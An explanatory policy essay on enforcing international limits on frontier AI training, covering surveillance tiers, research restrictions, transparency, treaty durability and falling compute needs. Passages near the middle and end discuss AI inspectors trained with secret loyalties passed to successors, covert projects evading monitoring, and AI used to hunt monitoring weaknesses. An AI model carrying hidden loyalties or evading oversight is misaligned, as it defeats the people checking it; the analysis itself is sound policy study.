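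The critic adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would argue about whether an AI project had become dangerous. One side might also destroy both countries' chips for unrelated reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for example, their destruction could leave China relatively stronger. A member of the Plan A team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly accept a better procedure. The team member added that open research and mutual exposure would improve on the status quo even if governments had to improvise the rest.

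MIRI's draft contains a dispute procedure, with a council, a technical body and deadlines for answering complaints, which could fill part of this gap. But either of the two members can veto any decision, so a serious disagreement would still end up with the two presidents. Friedman notes that even a supposedly trustless system requires parties to trust evidence standards and dispute-resolution bodies, and that monitoring cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the deal as their relative power changes.

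### Is this still an alternative to a pivotal act?

An airstrike on one data center does not meet the definition of a pivotal act. It doesn't require advanced AI, it stops only one project, and it may have to be repeated the next year. The target could also have avoided the strike by obeying a known rule, whereas burning all the world's GPUs would hit every owner, including governments that had never broken a rule.

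The difference is clearest among states that have signed, because they would have accepted the rule and the penalty in advance, as with the kill switches in Plan A. It is smaller for a state that never joined, because the coalition would be using force against a country that had not consented. MAIM requires no consent and leaves each state to judge its rivals. MIRI's draft has a council and procedures, but it comes closer to MAIM than they suggest because one member may strike before the others have reviewed its evidence.

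Whether enforcement would do less harm than a pivotal act depends on how often governments have to carry out the threat. If each strike on a nuclear-armed state had an independent 5% chance of starting a major war, one strike might be a tolerable last resort, but ten would have about a 40% chance of starting one. Enforcement is therefore much safer if the threat deters nearly everyone than if governments must strike repeatedly to keep it credible.

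It also depends on hitting the right building. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, about one in nine of those that failed both the AI's check and an independent inspection was innocent. A state outside the agreement would not let inspectors in, so governments would have the weakest evidence about the countries where they were most likely to use force.

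## The surveillance that enforcement would require

Governments could lower the risk of striking the wrong building by collecting better evidence, but they would have to watch more people to do so. The proposals differ greatly in how intrusive their monitoring would be. The table starts with the least intrusive kind.

| What governments would watch | Who asks for it | Who would be affected | Closest existing practice |
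|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and sales | MIRI's draft, Plan A | A few manufacturers and their customers | Registers of controlled medicines |
| Data centers and power use | MIRI's draft, Plan A | Data center owners, perhaps all large users of electricity | Nuclear safeguards inspections |
| Cloud customers | UN Scientific Advisory Board | Companies that rent many chips | Identity checks by banks |
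| Content of workloads | Plan A | Most people who use AI | AI companies' own checks for misuse |
| Researchers and publications | MIRI's draft | Thousands of specialists, possibly tens of thousands | Secrecy rules for nuclear research |
| Personal computers | Nobody at present | Billions of people | None on this scale |

### From chip factories to personal computers

Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this system with American rules for medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. The rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages but hardly affect people outside the medical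 system. The comparison works well for factories but is less reassuring about customers, because the medicine database also records what individual patients take.

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is stricter. It would give each country 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100s, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register with serial numbers. The country would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

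Declared sites would have resident inspectors, cameras, and power meters. This would be intrusive for the operators, but other industries already operate under similar monitoring. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector present. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. Searching for undeclared sites would affect more outsiders. If utilities handed over the records of every large electricity account, officials would also learn about factories and hospitals that have nothing to do with AI.

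Checks on cloud customers resemble the "know your customer" rules under which banks verify who their clients are. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government adopted similar rules in January 2026 for certain chip sales to China, requiring chipmakers to identify their customers and show that those customers identify their own. Officials learn from such a check who is renting the chips, but not what the renters do with them.

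Reading the workloads themselves is a much bigger step. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* sorts uses of AI models by risk. AI systems that build robots or chips, or do research relevant to engineered pandemics, would have to log everything they do. Guards would carry those logs to research data centers, where safety researchers could study them. Chatbots and most business uses could have "zero data retention", meaning the provider stores none of the conversation, but only if they ran on models behind the frontier.

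The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this promise of privacy is weak. Governments would have physical access to the data as readable text, and the plan caps full zero data retention at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It allows 100 million with partial protection and up to 100 billion with none, so at those limits full privacy would cover about a millionth of the total.

For ordinary conversation, the problem is smaller than that share suggests. If each H100-equivalent produced 2,500 tokens a second, 100,000 of them could write about 2,000 words a day for every person on Earth. But AI agents that run a company or plan an election campaign would use far more compute, and governments could read their work. The critic's more serious objection is that the plan has elaborate measures to keep the two powers in the deal but nothing comparable to make them respect privacy.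 One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with a much larger private share, and that most of the alternatives would lead to worse surveillance. Even if both points are right, a government could still drop the privacy rules later.

Companies already read some of this material. Months before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI banned the attacker's account over violent posts. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed whether to alert the authorities, and the company decided against it. Users' conversations are not private now, though a government that could search everyone's logs would have more power than a company that polices its own service.

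Nobody proposes monitoring personal computers at present. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, which no government could arrange in secret. If the production of consumer hardware were on course to double, the plan would limit production through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that the chips could not train AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable.

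### Why the circle widens

Governments can leave most people alone only as long as dangerous training needs a lot of compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required has fallen threefold each year. If that continues, a registration threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 within three years to give the same protection, and to 0.2 H100s, roughly the performance of one high-end gaming card, after four. A single discovery can also lower the requirement by about as much as two years of this decline. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

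As hardware gets cheaper, more owners would have to register even if the threshold stays the same. If the price of computing power kept falling by 30% a year, the equivalent of 16 H100s would cost about $14,000 in 2035 instead of $500,000, and many small businesses would own enough to need registration.

Financial reporting has already spread in this way. In the 1970s the United States began requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and it kept that threshold for the next 50 years while prices rose about sevenfold. Without any vote to extend it, a rule aimed at large sums came to cover the price of a used car.

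MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms and chips largely so that governments never have a reason to monitor billions of computers. Governments would instead monitor some thousands of specialists now. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the research restrictions work, because if they fail, the world could end up with both kinds of surveillance.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. One of his examples is a world where anyone could build a nuclear bomb from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be 8,000 potential attackers.

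Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives. A society could respond by restricting technology or changing people's motives, but Bostrom concentrates on much stronger policing and global governance.

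To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that are always on. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can send help or the police. If this cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output. Bostrom doesn't recommend building the system and discusses its dangers, including that a tyrant could use it.

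The most important objection is that the surveillance could do as much harm as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a stable world dictatorship would itself be a global catastrophe. Past dictatorships have fallen to dissidents, rival factions or foreign competition, and worldwide surveillance could suppress all of these. The surveillance would also be certain, while the catastrophic technology it guards against may never be invented. A government could still cite that possibility to justify almost any intrusion.

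Errors would be a problem even for an honest government. If the AI wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers worldwide would have to deal with 8,000 innocent people daily, or about 3 million a year.

Unlike making a bomb in a kitchen, training frontier AI still takes thousands of specialized chips from a few factories, so governments can monitor the chips instead of people. Bostrom's argument would apply much more directly if anyone could train a dangerous model on a gaming computer. People who expect that to happen see it as a reason to slow research early, while milder measures still work.

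### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better AI chips, on training methods that work outside monitored sites, and on ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. An international office would classify each restricted topic as either controlled or prohibited. Officials would monitor controlled research, and governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

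American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on these topics or who work in neighboring fields, track where they work, and place auditors in selected organizations. This affects fewer people than logging AI use does, but officials would follow them through their careers. The monitoring could also grow beyond the 5,000 or so researchers at top AI companies, since some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and perhaps tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

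There are precedents for most of this. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Courts have not settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. From 1994, an international center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, which suggests a gentler way to treat AI researchers who lose their jobs. Cryptography is a less encouraging precedent, because strong encryption software spread around the world even though the United States controlled cryptography as a weapons technology until 1996.

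Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. The hardest part may be deciding which research to restrict. A method that lets a medical model learn from fewer patients might also let a general model learn from less text, and the office could move the boundary after a project had started. Detection is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to notice a large secret effort, but a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The restrictions would then mainly constrain people who obey the law, but that includes most researchers, and the field would slow considerably without their work.

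### Publishing research instead

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach, in which the public would do much of the watching and would mainly watch AI companies. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts "total research transparency" second among its principles, after buying time. AI companies would have to open nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments to the public, and anyone could buy time on the research data centers and test the latest models.

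The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would keep model weights and some training data in a database that no person can read directly. Almost everything else could leave the data center on request, through a connection limited to about 1 MB a second. At that speed, a thief with the whole connection could extract a one-terabyte model in under 12 days, so the limit is not enough on its own. The plan would also make customers bid for the bandwidth and require that a copy of everything that leaves be published.

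The authors hope that openness will improve regulation, because officials would no longer depend on experts from the companies they regulate. Openness would also reduce the pressure on companies to race each other, since no company could profit for long from a secret method. A company planning a forbidden run would have to fool everyone who might analyze its logs, which is harder than fooling a few overworked auditors.

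The main drawback of transparency is that covert projects can read the research too. The authors very roughly guess that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. They put the figure at 47% under "filtered" transparency, where researchers work inside a secure area and auditors publish redacted reports, and at 14% if the researchers could not leave or communicate with anyone outside. The authors accept the higher figure because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and they would separately limit how much algorithmic progress companies make. MIRI worries more about the algorithms themselves. If its concern is justified, openness at the laboratories could eventually lead to more surveillance elsewhere, because each published improvement lowers the compute a violator needs.

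Critics doubt that companies and states would give up their secrets. Friedman considers China poorly suited to radical transparency and independent auditing, and thinks Plan A credits each country with the other's strengths. A commenter on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* expects the incentives to keep secrets to be too strong, financially for companies and geopolitically for states. Plan A's authors expect opposition from leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch. They also admit that companies might avoid safety tests with embarrassing results if they could not keep the results private. They reply that Plan A can work with filtered transparency, so critics can reject full openness without rejecting the plan.

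### Misuse of the monitoring system

An AI system that can look inside every data center would be useful to anyone who wanted to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group take over a state, including an established democracy. The report is about AI in companies, governments and armies, but all three risks also apply to an enforcement agency.

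One risk is that leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Even dictators have needed many people to cooperate. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 full-time staff to control a population of 16 million, and some of them could have refused an order or leaked it. An AI monitoring system would need far fewer people, so fewer could object if someone turned it against journalists or opposition parties.

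Another danger is that the developer of an AI inspector could train a secret loyalty into it. Forethought warns that AI systems could pass such a loyalty on when they help to build their successors, so each upgrade of the inspector would need a new check. Those who proposed total research transparency said it would practically eliminate this threat, but they have since acknowledged that most of the training data would stay in the closed database, where only AI systems could audit it fully. An investigator would then have to trust one AI's judgment that another has no secret loyalty.

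The last is exclusive access to powerful AI, which enforcement could create. If an agency stops everyone else from building frontier systems while it uses one to watch them, its leaders have the monopoly that Forethought warns about. Alignment does not solve this, because a system can be aligned with the few people who control it.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their agreement, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That reply is strong only for readers who expect superintelligence soon. MIRI's draft also avoids creating a monopoly on frontier AI, since it doesn't rely on an advanced AI enforcer. But its technical body would give the United States and China everything it learns.

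Several safeguards could reduce the risk, but most of the evidence for them comes from small trials or other fields.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers | One developer's hidden loyalty deciding every case | Proposed; no public trial of rival AI inspectors on the same site |
| Narrow access and short answers | Officials browsing through secrets | A demonstration with a fixed program, but not with an AI that investigates |
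| Joint control | One person or government acting alone | Long used for nuclear weapons; only proposed for AI inspectors and chip licences |
| Erasure after each inspection | A growing file on everyone inspected | Engineers have timed it on small equipment, but not at a frontier site |
| Audits for secret loyalties | A corrupted inspector entering service | Tests on models with planted faults, with mixed results |

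Technical limits on what officials can see prevent misuse better than rules about how they may use the information. The FBI had detailed rules for searching a database of foreign intelligence, but a court opinion unsealed in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches, including some on people arrested at protests and on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An AI inspector that can only report whether a site followed the rules gives officials much less to misuse.

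Joint control protects the United States and China from each other, but it does little to protect their citizens or other countries if the two governments agree to abuse the system, for instance by ending the privacy protections in Plan A. Guarding against that would require independent courts, legislatures and public records, which are much weaker in some countries than in others.

Using several suppliers conflicts with the purpose of enforcement. Forethought wants AI developers to share advanced capabilities with multiple independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access to them, but each additional party is another possible source of a dangerous system. Plan A accepts this risk. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

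Erasure also has a drawback, because it can destroy evidence that an inspector was misused. An agency could erase what its AI saw and still keep a permanent record of who sent it, where it went and what they asked it. Forethought recommends putting protections against AI-enabled coups in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, because a leader who already has that help may be able to remove the protections.

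## Trend data on how long limits could hold

Both the limits and the protections against misuse would have to last as long as the agreement does. Better training methods may weaken the limits fastest. Within several years, they could let someone with a handful of chips do what now takes a giant data center.

### How fast training gets cheaper

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. No single test could show this over a long period, because models soon get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

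1. Models in the same family differ in size but share the same methods, so they show what extra compute buys. In three families of Meta's Llama models, multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 units on average.
2. Among the leading models, capability rose by 0.297 units a year more than the growth in compute could explain. To gain that much from compute alone, developers would have needed *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much.

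The first step is the weaker of the two. The yearly improvement could be anywhere from none to 50-fold depending on the Llama family, and the researchers distrust the family with the highest figures. They also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large runs.

Other estimates are mostly lower. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute required halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model with a given test performance falls five- to tenfold a year. According to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), better algorithms account for about threefold of that, and competition and cheaper hardware account for the rest.

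MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, so it measures how quickly others can catch up with existing capabilities. That is the relevant rate for a covert project, but it can't continue for long. After five years of 60-fold annual progress, a run that takes 10^26 operations today would take one H100 about five minutes.

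In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. This figure is the company's own report, not a statistical estimate, and it gives a ceiling for most of the models without measuring a rate of improvement. But it shows that a company can now build leading models below the threshold at which California's law begins to apply. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that threshold.

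The disclosure worried some supporters of compute limits. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute, since unmonitored chips might already be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models may have used more compute. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10^26. Limits would hold for longer if the dangerous capabilities need more compute than today's typical models.

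The rate of improvement may also be rising. OpenAI published data on how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed set of its own code after pretraining, the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and applied two years of research at once when it fixed the problem. Improvement on general measures of capability did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Even if gw is right, a limit that looked safe one year could be out of date the next.

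### What this does to a limit

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, it will be 10^26 ÷ 6^5, or about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, after five years. If restrictions slow the decline to 1.5-fold a year, it will be about 1.3 × 10^25. The table compares four rates, and its last column gives the time until 16 H100s, the registration threshold in MIRI's draft, could complete the training run in 100 days.

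| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after five years | H100s needed for a 100-day run by then | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 2.8-fold (Epoch AI) | 5.5 × 10^23 | 160 | 7.2 |
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, discussed below) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 710 | 10.1 |
| 1.5-fold (assumed, with restrictions) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,800 | 18.5 |

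If the dangerous capability took 100 times as much compute, the limits would hold 2.6 years longer at the sixfold rate and 11 years longer at the 1.5-fold rate, so slower progress also extends any existing safety margin.

Lowering the limits every year would keep the protection constant, but at the sixfold rate, MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to 1.3 × 10^20 within five years. A single H100 can perform that many operations in under four days, so enforcing the limit would require the wider surveillance that most of the proposals try to avoid.

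Regulators would meanwhile face pressure to raise the limits. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to either raise such thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the count may grow more slowly, but only because developers need less compute. Raising the threshold to keep the paperwork manageable would therefore leave more and more of the dangerous runs below it.

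Limits could also be based on something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining error and other measurements, and cross each one only after getting better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes the data but points out that pretraining error does not reflect reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model, its ability to escape monitoring, and the share of development work that AI does.

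Limits enforced by testing models would not become outdated just because training got cheaper. But a verifier can test a model only after someone hands it over, so these limits would work for known companies but not for covert projects.

### Would restrictions slow the improvement?

Ho and colleagues estimate that if developers kept training compute fixed, better methods alone would raise capabilities by about 0.3 units a year. The leading models have been gaining 0.55 units a year, so more than half of that progress would continue under a cap on the size of training runs. The estimate assumes that researchers would find improvements just as quickly under a cap, which is doubtful.

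Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that much of algorithmic progress depends on scale. They removed modern features from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. They also compared the transformer with an older design at several sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only a 29th as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the large runs of 2023, they estimated that all the improvements since 2012 had reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of this reduction on a logarithmic scale.

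In very small runs, ten years of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain in efficiency, or about 1.35-fold a year. This would help enforcement, because a covert project with few chips would benefit less from published methods than a large company does. A cap could also keep researchers from recognizing ideas that help only in runs above the cap. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. But their largest models had only 29 million parameters, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since 2023.

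Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks that scale matters less than this suggests. He guesses that companies compare new methods with those from the previous few months or year, before training runs have grown much. In his hypothetical example, a company measures an improvement of about threefold a year, and would still have measured 2.5-fold with compute held fixed. Over five years, the compute needed to match a run of 10^26 operations would fall to 4 × 10^23 at the first rate and 10^24 at the second, so a cap on run size would delay the erosion by only about a year. A cap that lasted decades might do more, because researchers would never get to test their ideas in larger runs.

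Cutting the compute available for research should have a stronger effect than capping individual runs. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow AI research about sixfold, which would reduce a sixfold yearly improvement to about 1.35-fold, or between 1.25-fold and 1.7-fold across the estimate's interval. The assumed rate of 1.5-fold is therefore plausible only if governments take away most of the field's research compute, since a cap on the largest runs alone would probably not slow progress that much.

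Governments would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a broad definition because restricting harmless work does less damage than missing work that speeds up AI. They treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which is reasonable only if the important gains appear at large scale.

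### Hardware and its spread

Hardware improves more slowly than algorithms do on the higher estimates. If chip performance for the same price doubles every two years, the same work becomes 5.7 times cheaper in five years. At $40,000 for each H100 and its share of the server, the chips for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations cost about $1.2 billion today. If algorithms also improve sixfold a year, the chips for the same capability would cost about $26,000 after five years. If algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, they would cost $27 million, which many companies and every government could afford. Restricting research would therefore keep the capability away from individuals much longer than from states.

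Spending has spread chips faster than falling prices alone would have. Epoch AI estimated that compute for the largest training runs grew 4.6-fold a year, mostly because developers about tripled their spending each year. An agreement could slow this growth by controlling chip sales, but it could not erase what owners had already learned about building and running large data centers.

Forethought estimates that before Plan A's deal, China has 8% of the world's compute and the United States has 80%. China's share would be 16 million of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents. If China stayed outside an agreement, its own factories could keep adding to this stock without foreign suppliers or inspectors. If the United States stopped adding chips while China doubled its stock every year, China would catch up in a little over three years. Chinese production is much less of a problem as long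 as both countries sign and inspect each other's factories. But Plan A would raise China's share to 20% by 2040, so the United States would have a smaller lead if the deal then failed.

### How long agreements last

According to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest risk of moving too slowly under Plan A is that the deal collapses. The best-known nuclear agreements have lasted from two years to more than half a century.

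| Agreement | In force | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | 56 | Still in force, though North Korea left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START | 1994–2009 | 15 | It expired on schedule |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |
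| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | 2 | The United States left |

The six agreements were in force for a combined total of about 150 years and had five endings, a rate of about 3% a year. The list is short and not a random sample, and the rate would be about 5% without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. START had a successor within 14 months, so its expiry did less damage than the other endings.

With a 3% chance of collapse each year, an agreement has a 74% chance of lasting ten years, a 54% chance of lasting 20 (0.97^20), and a 30% chance of lasting 40. Plan A is more pessimistic about its own proposal. According to Friedman, it estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6% a year, which would leave a 27% chance of lasting 20 years.

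Verification can also stop while a treaty remains in force. The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, so the treaty had on-site inspections for only nine of its 15 years. Nuclear arsenals change slowly enough for satellites to cover some of that gap. If the compute needed to reach a given AI capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of more than 46,000 during a six-year gap in AI inspections.

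What ends a regime first therefore depends on the rate of technical progress. At the sixfold rate, progress would undermine the limits within about four years, when even an agreement with a 6% yearly risk of collapse would probably still be in force. At the 1.5-fold rate, the limits could remain useful for 18 years, but an agreement with that risk would have less than an even chance of lasting 11.

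### Chips held in reserve

The longer an agreement lasts, the more dangerous its collapse could be, because legal chips would keep building up. Tom Davidson of Forethought estimates that under Plan A the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If each tenfold increase speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks after a collapse in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day after one in 2040 (about 600 times faster). More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start one.

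Davidson doubts that a government would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy the other side's data centers. Fear of a counterstrike deters attacks under nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage the victim of a violation from punishing the violator, since the victim would lose its own data centers too. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which might by then make up most of the economy, and the violator might already have copied its model to safety. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but humans could no longer stop a strike triggered by a false alarm.

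A member of the Plan A team, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's review, argued that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. That is a reasonable answer to the danger of covert projects, but it doesn't address Davidson's main worry, because a government that openly left the deal would have all its legal chips.

Davidson tentatively prefers to stop adding chips and let permitted AI improve slowly through better methods. If that proved unsafe, governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. However, methods leak to covert projects, while chips do not. He would reduce the leak by favoring methods that work only at large scale and tailoring them to hardware that covert projects lack. Adding chips may also be the safer way to improve AI, because developers could use large models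 that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones that reason in a form people cannot follow. Davidson is not sure whether a regime that becomes ineffective sooner is better than one that fails more violently.

### Can the enforcers' AI keep up?

An agreement that freezes AI capabilities would freeze the enforcers' AI too. If the coalition kept using a system that took 10^26 operations to train, a violator limited to a hundredth of that could match it after 2.6 years at the sixfold rate, or 11 years at the 1.5-fold rate. The coalition would still have many more chips and could run many more copies, but it would no longer have the better system. It could keep that advantage only by authorizing new versions of its own.

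The coalition has some lasting advantages. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a given discovery helps those with many chips more than those with few. Inspectors can also read everyone's published research, while a covert project has to work alone and keep its results secret. But a violator needs only one weakness in the monitoring. Davidson expects violators to use millions of expert-level AIs to search for one, and proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse to help with such searches. However, a covert project that trains its own model could leave out that refusal.

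The coalition would also need to notice when progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues simulated test scores to see whether their scale could reveal this. It usually detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without acceleration. In practice, the scale would measure only models that somebody had tested openly.

Better enforcement might make the politics more stable. Bayesian Investor, a blog, quotes the hope that powerful AI could enforce promises between a rising state and a declining one, which might otherwise prefer to fight while it still can. The blog adds that these abilities will be fairly weak when Plan A first needs them. The yearly risk of collapse could therefore be highest at the start, when the AI is still too weak to reassure anyone.

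### Enforcement as a bridge

Few serious advocates expect limits on training to last forever. Most see them as a temporary step toward a safer arrangement, though they disagree about what should come next. Yudkowsky and Soares want time to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would instead let AI reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, hold it there, and have billions of copies work on alignment inside guarded data centers.

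Plan A aims to finish the alignment work within a decade or two, before the agreement collapses, a covert project succeeds or dangerous training can be done on university equipment. Delay also leaves the world exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe AI might help prevent. If the alignment work took 15 years, the agreement would have a 63% chance of lasting that long at a 3% yearly risk of collapse, and a 38% chance at the yearly risk Plan A estimates.

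Around 2040, once people were very confident that their AI systems were aligned, governments would give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continued to make ordinary policy. The AI could then take until 2100 to make sure that superintelligence was safe. Enforcement would depend on AI with its own authority, much more like Goertzel's Nanny than an inspector that reports to governments.

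As the agreement weakened or training became cheaper, governments would feel more pressure to declare the alignment problem solved, even if the evidence had not improved. They could guard against this by agreeing at the start on what would count as proof and what to do if the deadline arrived before they had it.
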